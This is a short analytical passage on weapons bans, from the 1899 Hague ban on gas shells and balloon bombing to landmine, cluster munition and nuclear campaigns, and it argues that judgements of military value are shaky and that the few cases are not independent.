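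At the Hague conference of 1899, governments agreed to ban gas shells and, for five years, the dropping of explosives from balloons or similar craft. Neither weapon was routine at the time. The gas ban eventually became a lasting treaty, but the bombing ban lapsed as aircraft improved, because France, Germany and Russia would not renew it. Aerial bombing was still not normal by then, but it looked too useful to give up.

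Military value is hard to judge, however. The claim that governments give up weapons of little value cannot be tested if the only evidence of little value is that governments gave them up. Judgements of value also depend partly on habit. Many armies assumed that they needed mines until the Red Cross study and similar work prompted them to check. Nuclear planners may also assume more than they have tested, in which case routine could help preserve the arsenals by making them seem more useful than they are.

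The cases are also very few and not independent. Cluster munition campaigners learned from the landmine campaign, ICAN learned from both, and Nixon relied on nuclear weapons when he renounced biological ones. Nuclear weapons are the only ones in the table whose owners consider them essential to their own survival. They are also the most destructive, the most closely tied to national prestige and the only ones that nobody has used in war for eighty years. A single case is not enough to tell which of these differences has kept them in service.
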